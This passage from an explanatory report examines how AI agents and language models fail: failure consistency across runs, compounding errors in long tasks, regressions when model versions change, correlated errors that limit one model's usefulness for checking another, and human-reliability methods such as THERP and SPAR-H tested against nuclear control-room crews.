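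The size of this gap depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the twelve features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT agents no longer stood out. The program that predicted success was also not very accurate, scoring 0.69 where guessing would score 0.5. All the Llama agents ran in the same software framework, which may account for some of the difference.

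Banerjee and Raichura point out that an agent failing the same way on every task would be perfectly consistent by their measure. But their features record how much an agent searched or edited, not whether it misunderstood the bug, so two runs could score as similar and contain different mistakes.

### Failure types in a code editor

Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IDE-Bench*, classified the failures themselves. They gave 15 models 80 programming tasks in eight unpublished repositories (collections of a project's files), with tools for searching, editing and testing like those in a modern code editor. Each model attempted each task five times, which makes 6,000 runs. The researchers defined twelve failure types by rules that a program can apply to the record of a run. These were the most common:

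| Failure type | Rule | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Premature editing | The agent reads fewer than three files before its first edit | 63.0% |
| Thrashing | The agent edits the same file more than four times | 28.2% |
| Context loss | The agent reads the same file more than five times | 27.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one run can match several rules.

Such rules avoid disagreements between labellers, but they describe what the agent did, not why it failed. An agent may reread a file because it has lost track of the contents, or because it has just changed them. The 63% figure also covers only failed runs. Showing that early editing causes failure would also require knowing how often it happens in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.5 made its first successful edit after about five steps on average, sooner than most models, and still solved 84% of the tasks on the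 first attempt.

The types of failure differed by class of model. Open-weight and lightweight models edited prematurely in 80% to 95% of their failed runs. Several stronger models more often failed to settle on a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed context loss in 74.6% of its failed runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast showed thrashing in 69.7%.

Part of this contrast may come from the length of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 34 steps per run and Llama 4 Maverick only 11, which leaves little room to read one file six times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed every run on nine of the 80 tasks, which accounted for 45 of its failed runs. Its high rate of context loss may therefore be due as much to those nine tasks as to the model.

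Failure types also clustered by repository. Two repositories, a Java web application and a translation service, produced about 52% of the cases in which agents repeatedly misused tools. Two others, written largely in Python, produced about 82% of the cases in which agents got stuck on syntax errors. Each pair contained only a quarter of the tasks. A company could use this pattern to choose checks for each repository, adding a syntax check where syntax errors are common and stricter checks on tool calls where agents misuse tools.

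Some models varied much more than others across attempts at the same task. Mateega and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, across the five attempts at each task, of the share of automatic tests passed. It averaged about 3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks at least once (95%), but its results were less repeatable than those of Claude Opus 4.5. Differences between tasks accounted for only about half the variation in GPT-5.2's results, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 4.5.

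### How an early mistake affects later steps

Even a rare error becomes likely over a long run. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing t steps without an error is

p^t

An agent with a 99% success rate on each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success rate per step stays the same throughout a run.

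In one experiment, models received a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

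Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a text full of errors makes another error more likely.

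Larger models without reasoning were just as prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning models were not affected by the inserted errors. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Later work found that long runs can cause models to lose track of a count, an error that a test of single steps would miss. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models processed items one at a time while keeping a written count. Inserting blocks of extra text harmed the count far more than it harmed the processing of each item. The paper also cites an experiment by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, in which models lost track of the round number when they did not write it down.

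In Mehta's question-answering tests, runs of Llama 3.1 70B had diverged by the second action on about half the questions. The model was right 72% of the time on those questions and 86% on the others. Mehta argues that an early wrong action can commit an agent to a wrong path. That would fit Hägele and colleagues' finding that variance made up a larger share of the error in longer software-repair runs.

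When errors lead to further errors, the error rate per step is a poor guide to how many runs fail. Suppose 1,000 runs of 50 steps contain 500 errors, or one in every 100 steps. If the errors are independent, about 395 runs will contain at least one. If every run with errors has exactly five, only 100 runs will. In the second case, more runs finish without an error, but each failed run takes more work to repair.

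Errors that lead to others can also make an agent's failures look more predictable than they are. Suppose the invoice agent enters 50 invoices in one session, swaps the day and the month on the third, and then copies that mistake on the rest. Anyone who saw only that session would conclude that the model always misreads dates, but a second session might contain no date errors. Sinha and colleagues counted errors without sorting them into types, so it remains unclear how often models copy a particular mistake.

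### Whether similar runs fail alike

Consistent actions are weak evidence that an agent makes the same type of failure each time. Mehta's results on hard questions offer some support for this, since models often repeated the same few steps and got the answer wrong. But Mehta counts errors as consistent if the action sequences match and the majority result is wrong, even if the wrong answers differ.

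Runs that take different actions can also fail in the same way. On one *IDE-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed about 92% of the automatic tests on all five attempts, but never completed the task. Mateega and colleagues think the models got the main logic right but missed a detail, such as the required output format. If so, a single format check would catch the failure, whatever actions the agent had taken.

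The most direct evidence on repeated failures is Luan and colleagues' study of web-browsing agents, in which about two-thirds of single reruns repeated the original failure. To test whether similar actions predict such repeats, researchers could compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task and check whether pairs with similar action sequences share a failure type more often than other pairs. Mateega and colleagues' 6,000 runs would be suitable, but the failures would have to be relabelled according to what was wrong with the finished code. Existing labels such as premature editing, thrashing and context loss describe patterns of action, so runs with similar actions would tend to share them automatically.

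## New versions and different models

When a company replaces its model with a newer version, the two versions' failure rates show which is better on average, but not whether they fail on the same invoices or make the same mistakes. The company's checks and workarounds depend on which invoices fail and how, so it has to run both versions on the same invoices and compare the results one by one.

Suppose the old version fails on 60 of 1,000 invoices and the new one on 40:

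| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 915 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 15 |

The update has fixed 45 failures and introduced 25. An update that fixed 20 and introduced none would give the same two failure rates.

*Error consistency* measures how far two systems fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is the one for Cohen's kappa, with "pass" and "fail" as the only labels:

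κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two versions agree on 915 + 15 invoices, so the observed agreement is 0.93. If their failures were unrelated, both would pass an invoice with probability 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.9024 and both would fail it with probability 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.0024. The expected agreement is therefore about 0.905, and

κ = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

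Kappa would be 1 only if both versions failed on exactly the same invoices. The old version failed on 20 more invoices than the new one, so the highest possible kappa here is about 0.79.

Kappa counts an invoice that both versions get wrong as agreement, even if they make different errors. To find out whether the errors match, someone has to read the 15 shared failures. Suppose 9 are of the same type in both versions and 6 have changed type. Whether 9 is a lot depends on how many types of failure there are and how common each one is. If half of each version's failures are misread dates and half are dropped digits, seven or eight of the 15 would match by chance on average. With 20 equally common types, fewer than one would.

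The types of failure also determine whether the company's checks still work. Suppose the checks catch 95% of the old version's 60 failures, so that 3 get through. If the new version's 40 failures are all of familiar types, 2 will get through. But if the 25 new failures and the 6 changed ones are all of types that have no check, about 31 will get through, ten times as many as before, even though the new version fails a third less often.

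### Separating the update from random flips

Some of the 25 new failures may have nothing to do with the update. Suppose the old version fails on 30 invoices every time and on another 60 half the time, for an average of 60 failures per run. If the company runs it twice, about 15 invoices will pass the first time and fail the second, and another 15 will do the reverse. Comparing the two runs would show about 15 new failures even though the version hasn't changed.

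The company should therefore compare each version with itself as well. Let q₁ and q₂ be an invoice's failure rates under the old and new versions. The chance that a run of one version disagrees with a run of the other is

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) = [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] + (q₁ − q₂)²

The part in square brackets is how often two runs of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions. The last term is the effect of the update. In the example, the versions disagree on 70 invoices (45 + 25). If two runs of the old version disagree on 30 invoices and two runs of the new one on 20, ordinary variation accounts for 25 of the 70 and the update for the other 45. Alternating the runs of the two versions is best, so that an hour of server trouble affects both.

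*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom published comparisons of a model version with itself. The closest example it found was in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reported that answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

Changes in failure type also need to be compared with reruns of the same version. In the earlier study of web-browsing agents, about a third of single reruns did not repeat the original failure, although hardly any reruns succeeded. If failures on the invoices changed at a similar rate, about five of the 15 shared failures would change type without any update, so the six that changed in the example would not be evidence that the update had an effect.

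*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared versions of small open models on 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, with ten runs per question. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with reliable improvement on 306 questions and reliable deterioration on 254. Most of these changes were large, with a median of nine runs in ten. Qwen 3 did worse in law and Llama 3.1 did worse in physics than the versions they replaced, though both scored higher overall.

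Single runs were an unreliable measure of these changes. When Cacioli compared one run each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at temperature zero, the answers to 329 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The ten-run comparison found no reliable change on 83 of those questions. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

However, Cacioli's test sets a low bar for counting a question as changed. The threshold works out to a difference of two runs in ten, and if both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone will produce a difference that large in about half of comparisons. This matters little for the Qwen pair, where 84% of the changed questions shifted by at least four runs in ten. The Llama figures are less certain, partly because the paper reports 426 reliably changed questions in one place and numbers that add up to 591 in another.

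### Updates that break what worked

Early work on this problem came from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images and correct errors on about 5%, leaving accuracy unchanged.

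A more accurate model has fewer failures of any kind, so Yan and colleagues also divide the share of negative flips by the share that two unrelated models would produce. In the invoice example, if the two versions failed independently, the update would break 0.94 × 0.04 = 3.76% of the invoices. It breaks 2.5%, so the ratio is about 66%. When Yan and colleagues trained a smaller classifier twice, the ratio was about 30%. They reduced it to 11% by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on images that the old one got right, and the new model's accuracy hardly changed.

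In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips in language models. On one multiple-choice test, Llama 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1, but it got 10.3% of the questions wrong that Llama 1 had got right. An add-on trained partly to follow the old model reduced the negative flips by 40%.

Echterhoff and colleagues also counted questions that both versions got wrong but with different answers. They argue that people learn to cope with a model's known mistakes, so a different mistake can cause trouble even where the old version was already wrong. Counting these changes is close to tracking failure types, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a new type of failure. For example, if the old version drops the first digit of an amount and the new one drops the last, the answers differ but both versions have made the same type of mistake.

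More recent releases still get some answers wrong that their predecessors got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The instructions stayed the same between versions, and a grade counted as correct only if it matched a person's. With a simple prompt, 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and 28% did between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini.

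Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of the older model's correct grades. But accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, which is possible only if the 28% is a share of all grades. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that its predecessor got right. Yet its grades correlated with the human ones almost as well as the older model's did (0.56 against 0.61 on one set of queries, and 0.54 against 0.55 on the other). This suggests that it mostly applied a different standard, which would be easier to correct than scattered mistakes.

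The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. When the models had to answer a fixed set of questions about each passage before grading it, the same GPT update broke only 11.5% of the grades. But most other updates broke more grades with this more complicated prompt. For the change from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the share of broken grades rose from 4.8% to 11.5%.

Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini version three times on one set of queries to check for random variation. Each version's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, so its average was stable, but individual grades could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

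They also sorted the negative flips into types, though only for Gemini Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the older and newer versions' reasoning and named the main cause. These were the most common types:

| Cause of the new failure | Simple prompt | Question-by-question prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gave too much weight to one aspect | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| Interpreted the criteria too strictly | 13.9% | 8.2% |
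| Set the threshold for relevance too high | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| Gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Gave too much credit for a passing mention | 2.3% | 14.2% |

The second and third types are hard to tell apart, but the contrast between the prompts remains even if the two types are combined. A company that changes its prompt along with its model may therefore face quite different failures. The labels are less reliable than the counts, because Yu and colleagues checked only 50 of nearly 12,000 labels by hand and used one of the models under study to do the labelling.

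In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found new types of failure, including empty output, JavaScript in place of Python, and explanations added to answers that should have contained only code. None of these studies tracks the full mix of failures across an update. Even Yu and colleagues labelled only the new failures, so their results can't show how many old failures remained or whether those had changed type.

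Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several ways to predict which items an update will break in small open models. The warning signs they tested included the new version's low confidence and large differences between the two versions' probabilities. Low confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while differences between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

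These signals are weaker when a company doesn't know which questions the old version got right, which is usually the case. On one multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 at picking out negative flips among the questions the old version had got right, where 0.5 is guessing. Over all the questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new version is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

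Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they highlight, by 1.8 points, because the old version also fails on some items that the new one had fixed. If the company with the invoices went back to the old version entirely, it would fix 25 failures but bring back 45 others.

### Changes behind one model name

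A company can test an update only if it knows about it. Providers sometimes change the model or its settings without changing the name that customers use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports more than four months of hourly checks on 189 *endpoints*, the addresses through which software reaches a model. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to share details, and one said that it makes changes regularly.

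A change in the surrounding instructions can matter as much as a new model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions affected xAI's Grok. The paper also proposes a cheap way to detect changes by repeating prompts on which the model is close to switching between outputs. Because even a tiny change can alter the output on such a prompt, an alarm shows that something has changed but not that the model has become worse at the company's task. To check for that, the company also needs to retest the model on invoices it has so far always got right.

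Some changes in behaviour are large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

Other apparent changes may be random variation. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. Without several runs on each day, the failure could equally have been random. Public documents may not show which explanation is right, and *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can use them to tell when a deployed model has changed.

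### Two models with the same wrong answer

The item-by-item table works just as well for two different models as for two versions of one. If a company wants to use a second model to check the first, the important cell is the one for items both models get wrong. These failures matter most when both models give the same wrong answer, because comparing the answers won't reveal the error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, 71 models each answered about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option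 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

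Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two unrelated models would still choose the same one more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models look alike, because they would all choose the right answer and be marked wrong. The reason for the agreement makes little difference, though, to a company that is only deciding whether to trust a second model.

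Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted kappa to take account of which wrong answer each model gives. Their measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when the answers are the same. When each model gives one answer to a question with m options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. The rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. Suppose the 1,000 invoices were four-option questions with the same results. Kappa would be 0.26 however the 15 shared failures turned out. CAPA would be about 0.28 if the wrong answers matched on all 15, and 0.12 if they matched on none. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also picks up differences in confidence.

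Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the link remained after they accounted for the judged models' actual accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, because every shared mistake counted as correct, and too low for models more accurate than the judge. A company that estimates its failure rate this way should first compare a sample of the judge's grades with human grades.

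### When every model fails

Adding a third or fourth model may not help if all the models fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or any other method, can therefore answer at most 94.8% of the problems correctly. The best single model scored 83.6%.

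Measuring how strongly each pair of models' errors correlate is not enough to predict this limit. Here are two ways in which three models could each fail on two of four questions:

| Question | Models that fail, first case | Models that fail, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both cases, any two models fail together on one question, so every pair has the same correlation. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the actual share. Pairwise correlations don't capture problems that are hard for every model.

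The estimate is based on only 17 problems, so the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also not be real failures, because a fault in the answer key or the grading program would make every model appear wrong.

The test format also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question that all the models got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, all the models got the same 10 wrong. If about 50 models guess among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a large group of models look safer than it would be on a task without options, such as reading invoices.

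Chen's limit applies to systems that have to pick one of the models' answers. A company that sends disagreements to a clerk can do better, because the 67 models may give different answers even when all of them are wrong.

Different models fail more independently than repeated runs of one model. Chen compared three runs of the best model with a vote among three different models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated runs and 0.42 for the different models, and the vote among different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average. But when Chen formed groups of three without matching their accuracy, a majority vote did worse on average than the best model in the group, by 10 points on the harder test. The two weaker models often outvoted the strongest one.

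### What a second model catches

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break shared failures down into two parts. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of items that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. Suppose the invoice table describes two different models, with error rates of 6% and 4%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.27. The two parts are then 0.24% and 1.26%, which add up to 1.5%, or the 15 shared failures in 1,000.

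If the company uses the better model's entries and sends every disagreement to a clerk, the clerk will receive 25 of the 40 errors, plus any of the other 15 where the two wrong entries differ. The clerk will have to check at least 70 invoices, including 45 that the better model got right.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. They took each model's verdict both from its answer and from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise true statements from the model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements judging by their answers, and 9.1% judging by the probes. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. With the probes, a second model exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors. That is a smaller share than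 in the invoice example, partly because two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false statement can't disagree.

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing the second model from a different family, such as Llama to check Qwen, does little to reduce shared errors, although people often recommend it. With one type of probe, this choice lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly.

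This may be too pessimistic for more accurate models. The probes in that comparison were wrong about a fifth of the time, so chance alone produced about half of the overlap. If two models are each wrong only 5% of the time, chance produces very little of it. By the same formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut their shared errors by a quarter, from about 2.0% to 1.5% of items. But a less accurate model from another family could easily cancel that gain. At a correlation of 0.26, shared errors would return to 2.0% if the second model were wrong about 8% of the time.

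Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, for example, that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method found between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

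A company could also ask both models whether an invoice total is $480 and, separately, whether it is $840. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about at least one. But if the total is $480 and both models consistently accept $840 and reject $480, they don't contradict themselves or each other, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

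## How human operators fail

A clerk who settles the cases that models disagree on will also get some wrong. According to Kelly and Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers have studied human error since the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories examined it in aircraft weapons systems. Much of the later work concerns nuclear power plant control rooms, where crews follow written procedures and a simulator can present the same emergency to one crew after another.

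### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. A clerk who means to type $480 but types $840 has made a *slip*, a right intention carried out wrongly. A clerk who stops to answer the phone and forgets to enter the last line of an invoice has had a *lapse*, a failure of memory. A clerk who wrongly believes that 26/03/04 means 26 March 2004, and enters that date, has made a *mistake*, a wrong plan carried out as intended.

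People often catch their own slips because the number on the screen isn't the one they meant to type. They are less likely to catch a mistake because the result looks right to them. A mistake also tends to recur on every similar invoice until somebody corrects the clerk, while slips and lapses happen only some of the time. The result alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred, since a wrong date could be a mistake about the format or a slip by somebody who knew it.

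Kelly and Boring distinguish *active errors*, which trigger an accident, from *latent errors*, which leave a hidden fault behind. They conclude that latent errors contribute to accidents at least as much as active ones. A latent error can also lead to a shared-cause failure, even among careful people. For example, if a technician sets a gauge wrongly, every operator who relies on it may make mistakes.

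### Putting a number on one task

A *human error probability* is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. The best-known way to estimate it is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1983) describe in *Handbook of Human-Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

Suppose a pump supplying a plant's cooling water stops, and an operator has to start the spare one from a written procedure. The analyst first splits the task into steps that can go wrong. The operator might skip a line of the procedure or press the wrong switch in a row of similar ones. The analyst then looks up the probability of each error in the handbook's tables, say 0.003 for both.

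The analyst then multiplies each probability by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. If the multiplier is 2 for an experienced operator with a heavy workload, each step has a 0.006 chance of failure, and the chance of failing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.006)² ≈ 0.012

If the multiplier is 4 for a novice, the result is about 0.024. Finally, the analyst varies some assumptions to see how much the result changes. Kelly and Boring warn that people often misuse THERP by giving the whole task one probability without splitting it into steps.

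SPAR-H, a simpler method based on THERP, does start from the whole task. The starting probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out whether a pump is needed, and 0.001 for an action, such as starting it. The analyst then multiplies by eight factors, including time, stress and training. Kelly and Boring work through an example in which a crew has to restore the cooling water with barely enough time. They treat the diagnosis as easy and leave it out:

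| Step in the calculation | Multiplier | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability for an action | | 0.001 |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 0.01 |
| High stress | 2 | 0.02 |
| High complexity | 5 | 0.1 |

The multiplier for a poorly trained crew is 3, which would raise the result to 0.3. With more bad conditions, the product could exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) therefore include a correction in the method's handbook, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, for tasks with three or more unfavourable factors:

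corrected probability = N × S / (N × (S − 1) + 1)

N is the starting probability and S is the product of the multipliers. The correction lowers the 0.1 to 0.09 and the 0.3 to 0.23.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst judges each condition. If the analyst decided that the crew had extra time instead of barely enough, the multiplier for time would be 0.1 instead of 10, and the estimate would fall to 0.001.

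### What is measured and what is judged

These probabilities are only partly measured failure rates. THERP's tables combine data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical plants with expert estimates. SPAR-H takes its probabilities from THERP, and *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the SPAR-H handbook doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from. The analyst also has to make judgements, such as whether stress is high.

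Experts in a task are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Kelly and Boring point out that two experts who agree about a task may still give different numbers because they have different scales in mind. They also say that an expert's estimate should not replace data. Newer methods still use both data and expert judgement. The NRC gathered simulator results, records from nuclear plants and other industries, published experiments and expert judgement for IDHEAS, its more recent system.

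### When one error follows another

If two operators each have a 0.01 chance of missing a fault, and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. But they may have had the same training and be looking at the same misleading gauge. THERP allows for this with five levels of *dependence*. If k is the basic probability of the second failure, its probability after a first failure is as follows:

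| Dependence | Formula | If k = 0.01 | If k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With high dependence, the two operators both miss the fault about 51 times in 10,000 instead of once. The last column shows that a more careful second operator hardly helps. At low dependence, making that operator's basic error probability a hundred times lower only reduces the chance of a second failure after a first from 0.06 to 0.05.

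All five formulas have the form

a + (1 − a) × k

where a is the degree of dependence: 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. If both failures have the same basic probability, a is also the correlation between them. Chen's correlation of 0.42 between the errors of different language models, for example, would be just short of high dependence.

In SPAR-H, the analyst chooses the level of dependence between the two tasks by checking whether the crew and location are the same, whether the tasks are close together in time, and whether the crew gets new information in between. None of the levels covers a first failure that makes a second less likely, although Kelly and Boring mention that a failure can set off an alarm that makes people more careful.

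According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), the three middle values of *a* have no documented basis. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. In eight worked examples, each a pair of actions, every estimate of *a* was between 20% and 100%, above THERP's moderate level.

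These estimates are very uncertain because each comes from 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed both actions. Some are probably too high because Yang and Park assumed that the second action had a basic failure probability of 0.001, although the students failed the first action in 6% to 33% of trials. In one pair, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gives an a of 20%. If students had a 10% chance of failing the second action anyway, a would be 11%.

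The data come from SHEEP, a collection covering 36 students and 36 professional operators on simplified simulators. Two other collections, HuREX and SACADA, use full-scale simulators, which are closer to real control rooms but more expensive to run.

### Predictions against real crews

The largest test of these methods took place in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC in 2014, describes how 14 crews of licensed operators handled emergencies they hadn't been told about. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail each task. The analysts didn't know the results, and the staff who assessed the crews didn't know the predictions.

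In one emergency, a tube burst in a steam generator, the part of the plant where hot water from the reactor boils other water to drive the turbines. In another, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to cool the reactor in a different way before they ran dry. Each emergency had an easier and a harder version. The failures were spread very unevenly across the tasks, as these examples show:

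| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 |
| Start the emergency cooling in time, with two false gauge readings | 7 of 10 |
| Find and isolate the burst tube in time, with misleading indications | 7 of 14 |
| Find and isolate the burst tube in time, with normal indications | 1 of 14 |
| Start the emergency cooling in time, with correct gauge readings | 0 of 10 |

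Crews consistently failed on the leaking valve. The control panel showed little sign of a leak in the first five minutes, and the procedure led the crews on to other steps. One team of analysts had estimated the chance of failure at only 0.025, assuming that the crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they had started the right procedure.

Many of the other teams also underestimated the hardest tasks. For a typical task in the burst-tube emergency, predictions differed by a factor of about 100, even after excluding the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, they differed by a factor of about ten, but by then the analysts had seen the burst-tube results. Taken together, the predictions roughly followed the order of difficulty, especially for the harder tasks in the burst-tube emergency. No method's predictions were always too high or always too low, so a company can't treat any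 one method's results as a safe upper limit.

Two teams used SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error probabilities, and got different results. One team treated most tasks as pure actions, with a starting error probability of 0.001, and underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. The other team included diagnosis in every task in the loss-of-water emergency and didn't have this problem. The handbook's wording could support either choice.

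The experiment is a much weaker test of low probabilities. When none of 14 crews fails, the true failure probability could plausibly be from 0.0001 to 0.13. It would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a probability is below 0.001, the value SPAR-H starts from for an action.

The test also raised doubts about dependence between failures. The seven crews that started the emergency cooling too late to meet the first deadline all started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had expected the first failure to make a second much more likely, and their estimates were too high. If the chance of a second failure had been 0.51, the table's value for high dependence, all seven crews would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. At 0.15, the value for moderate dependence, they would have done so about a third of the time, so seven crews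 are too few to rule out moderate dependence.

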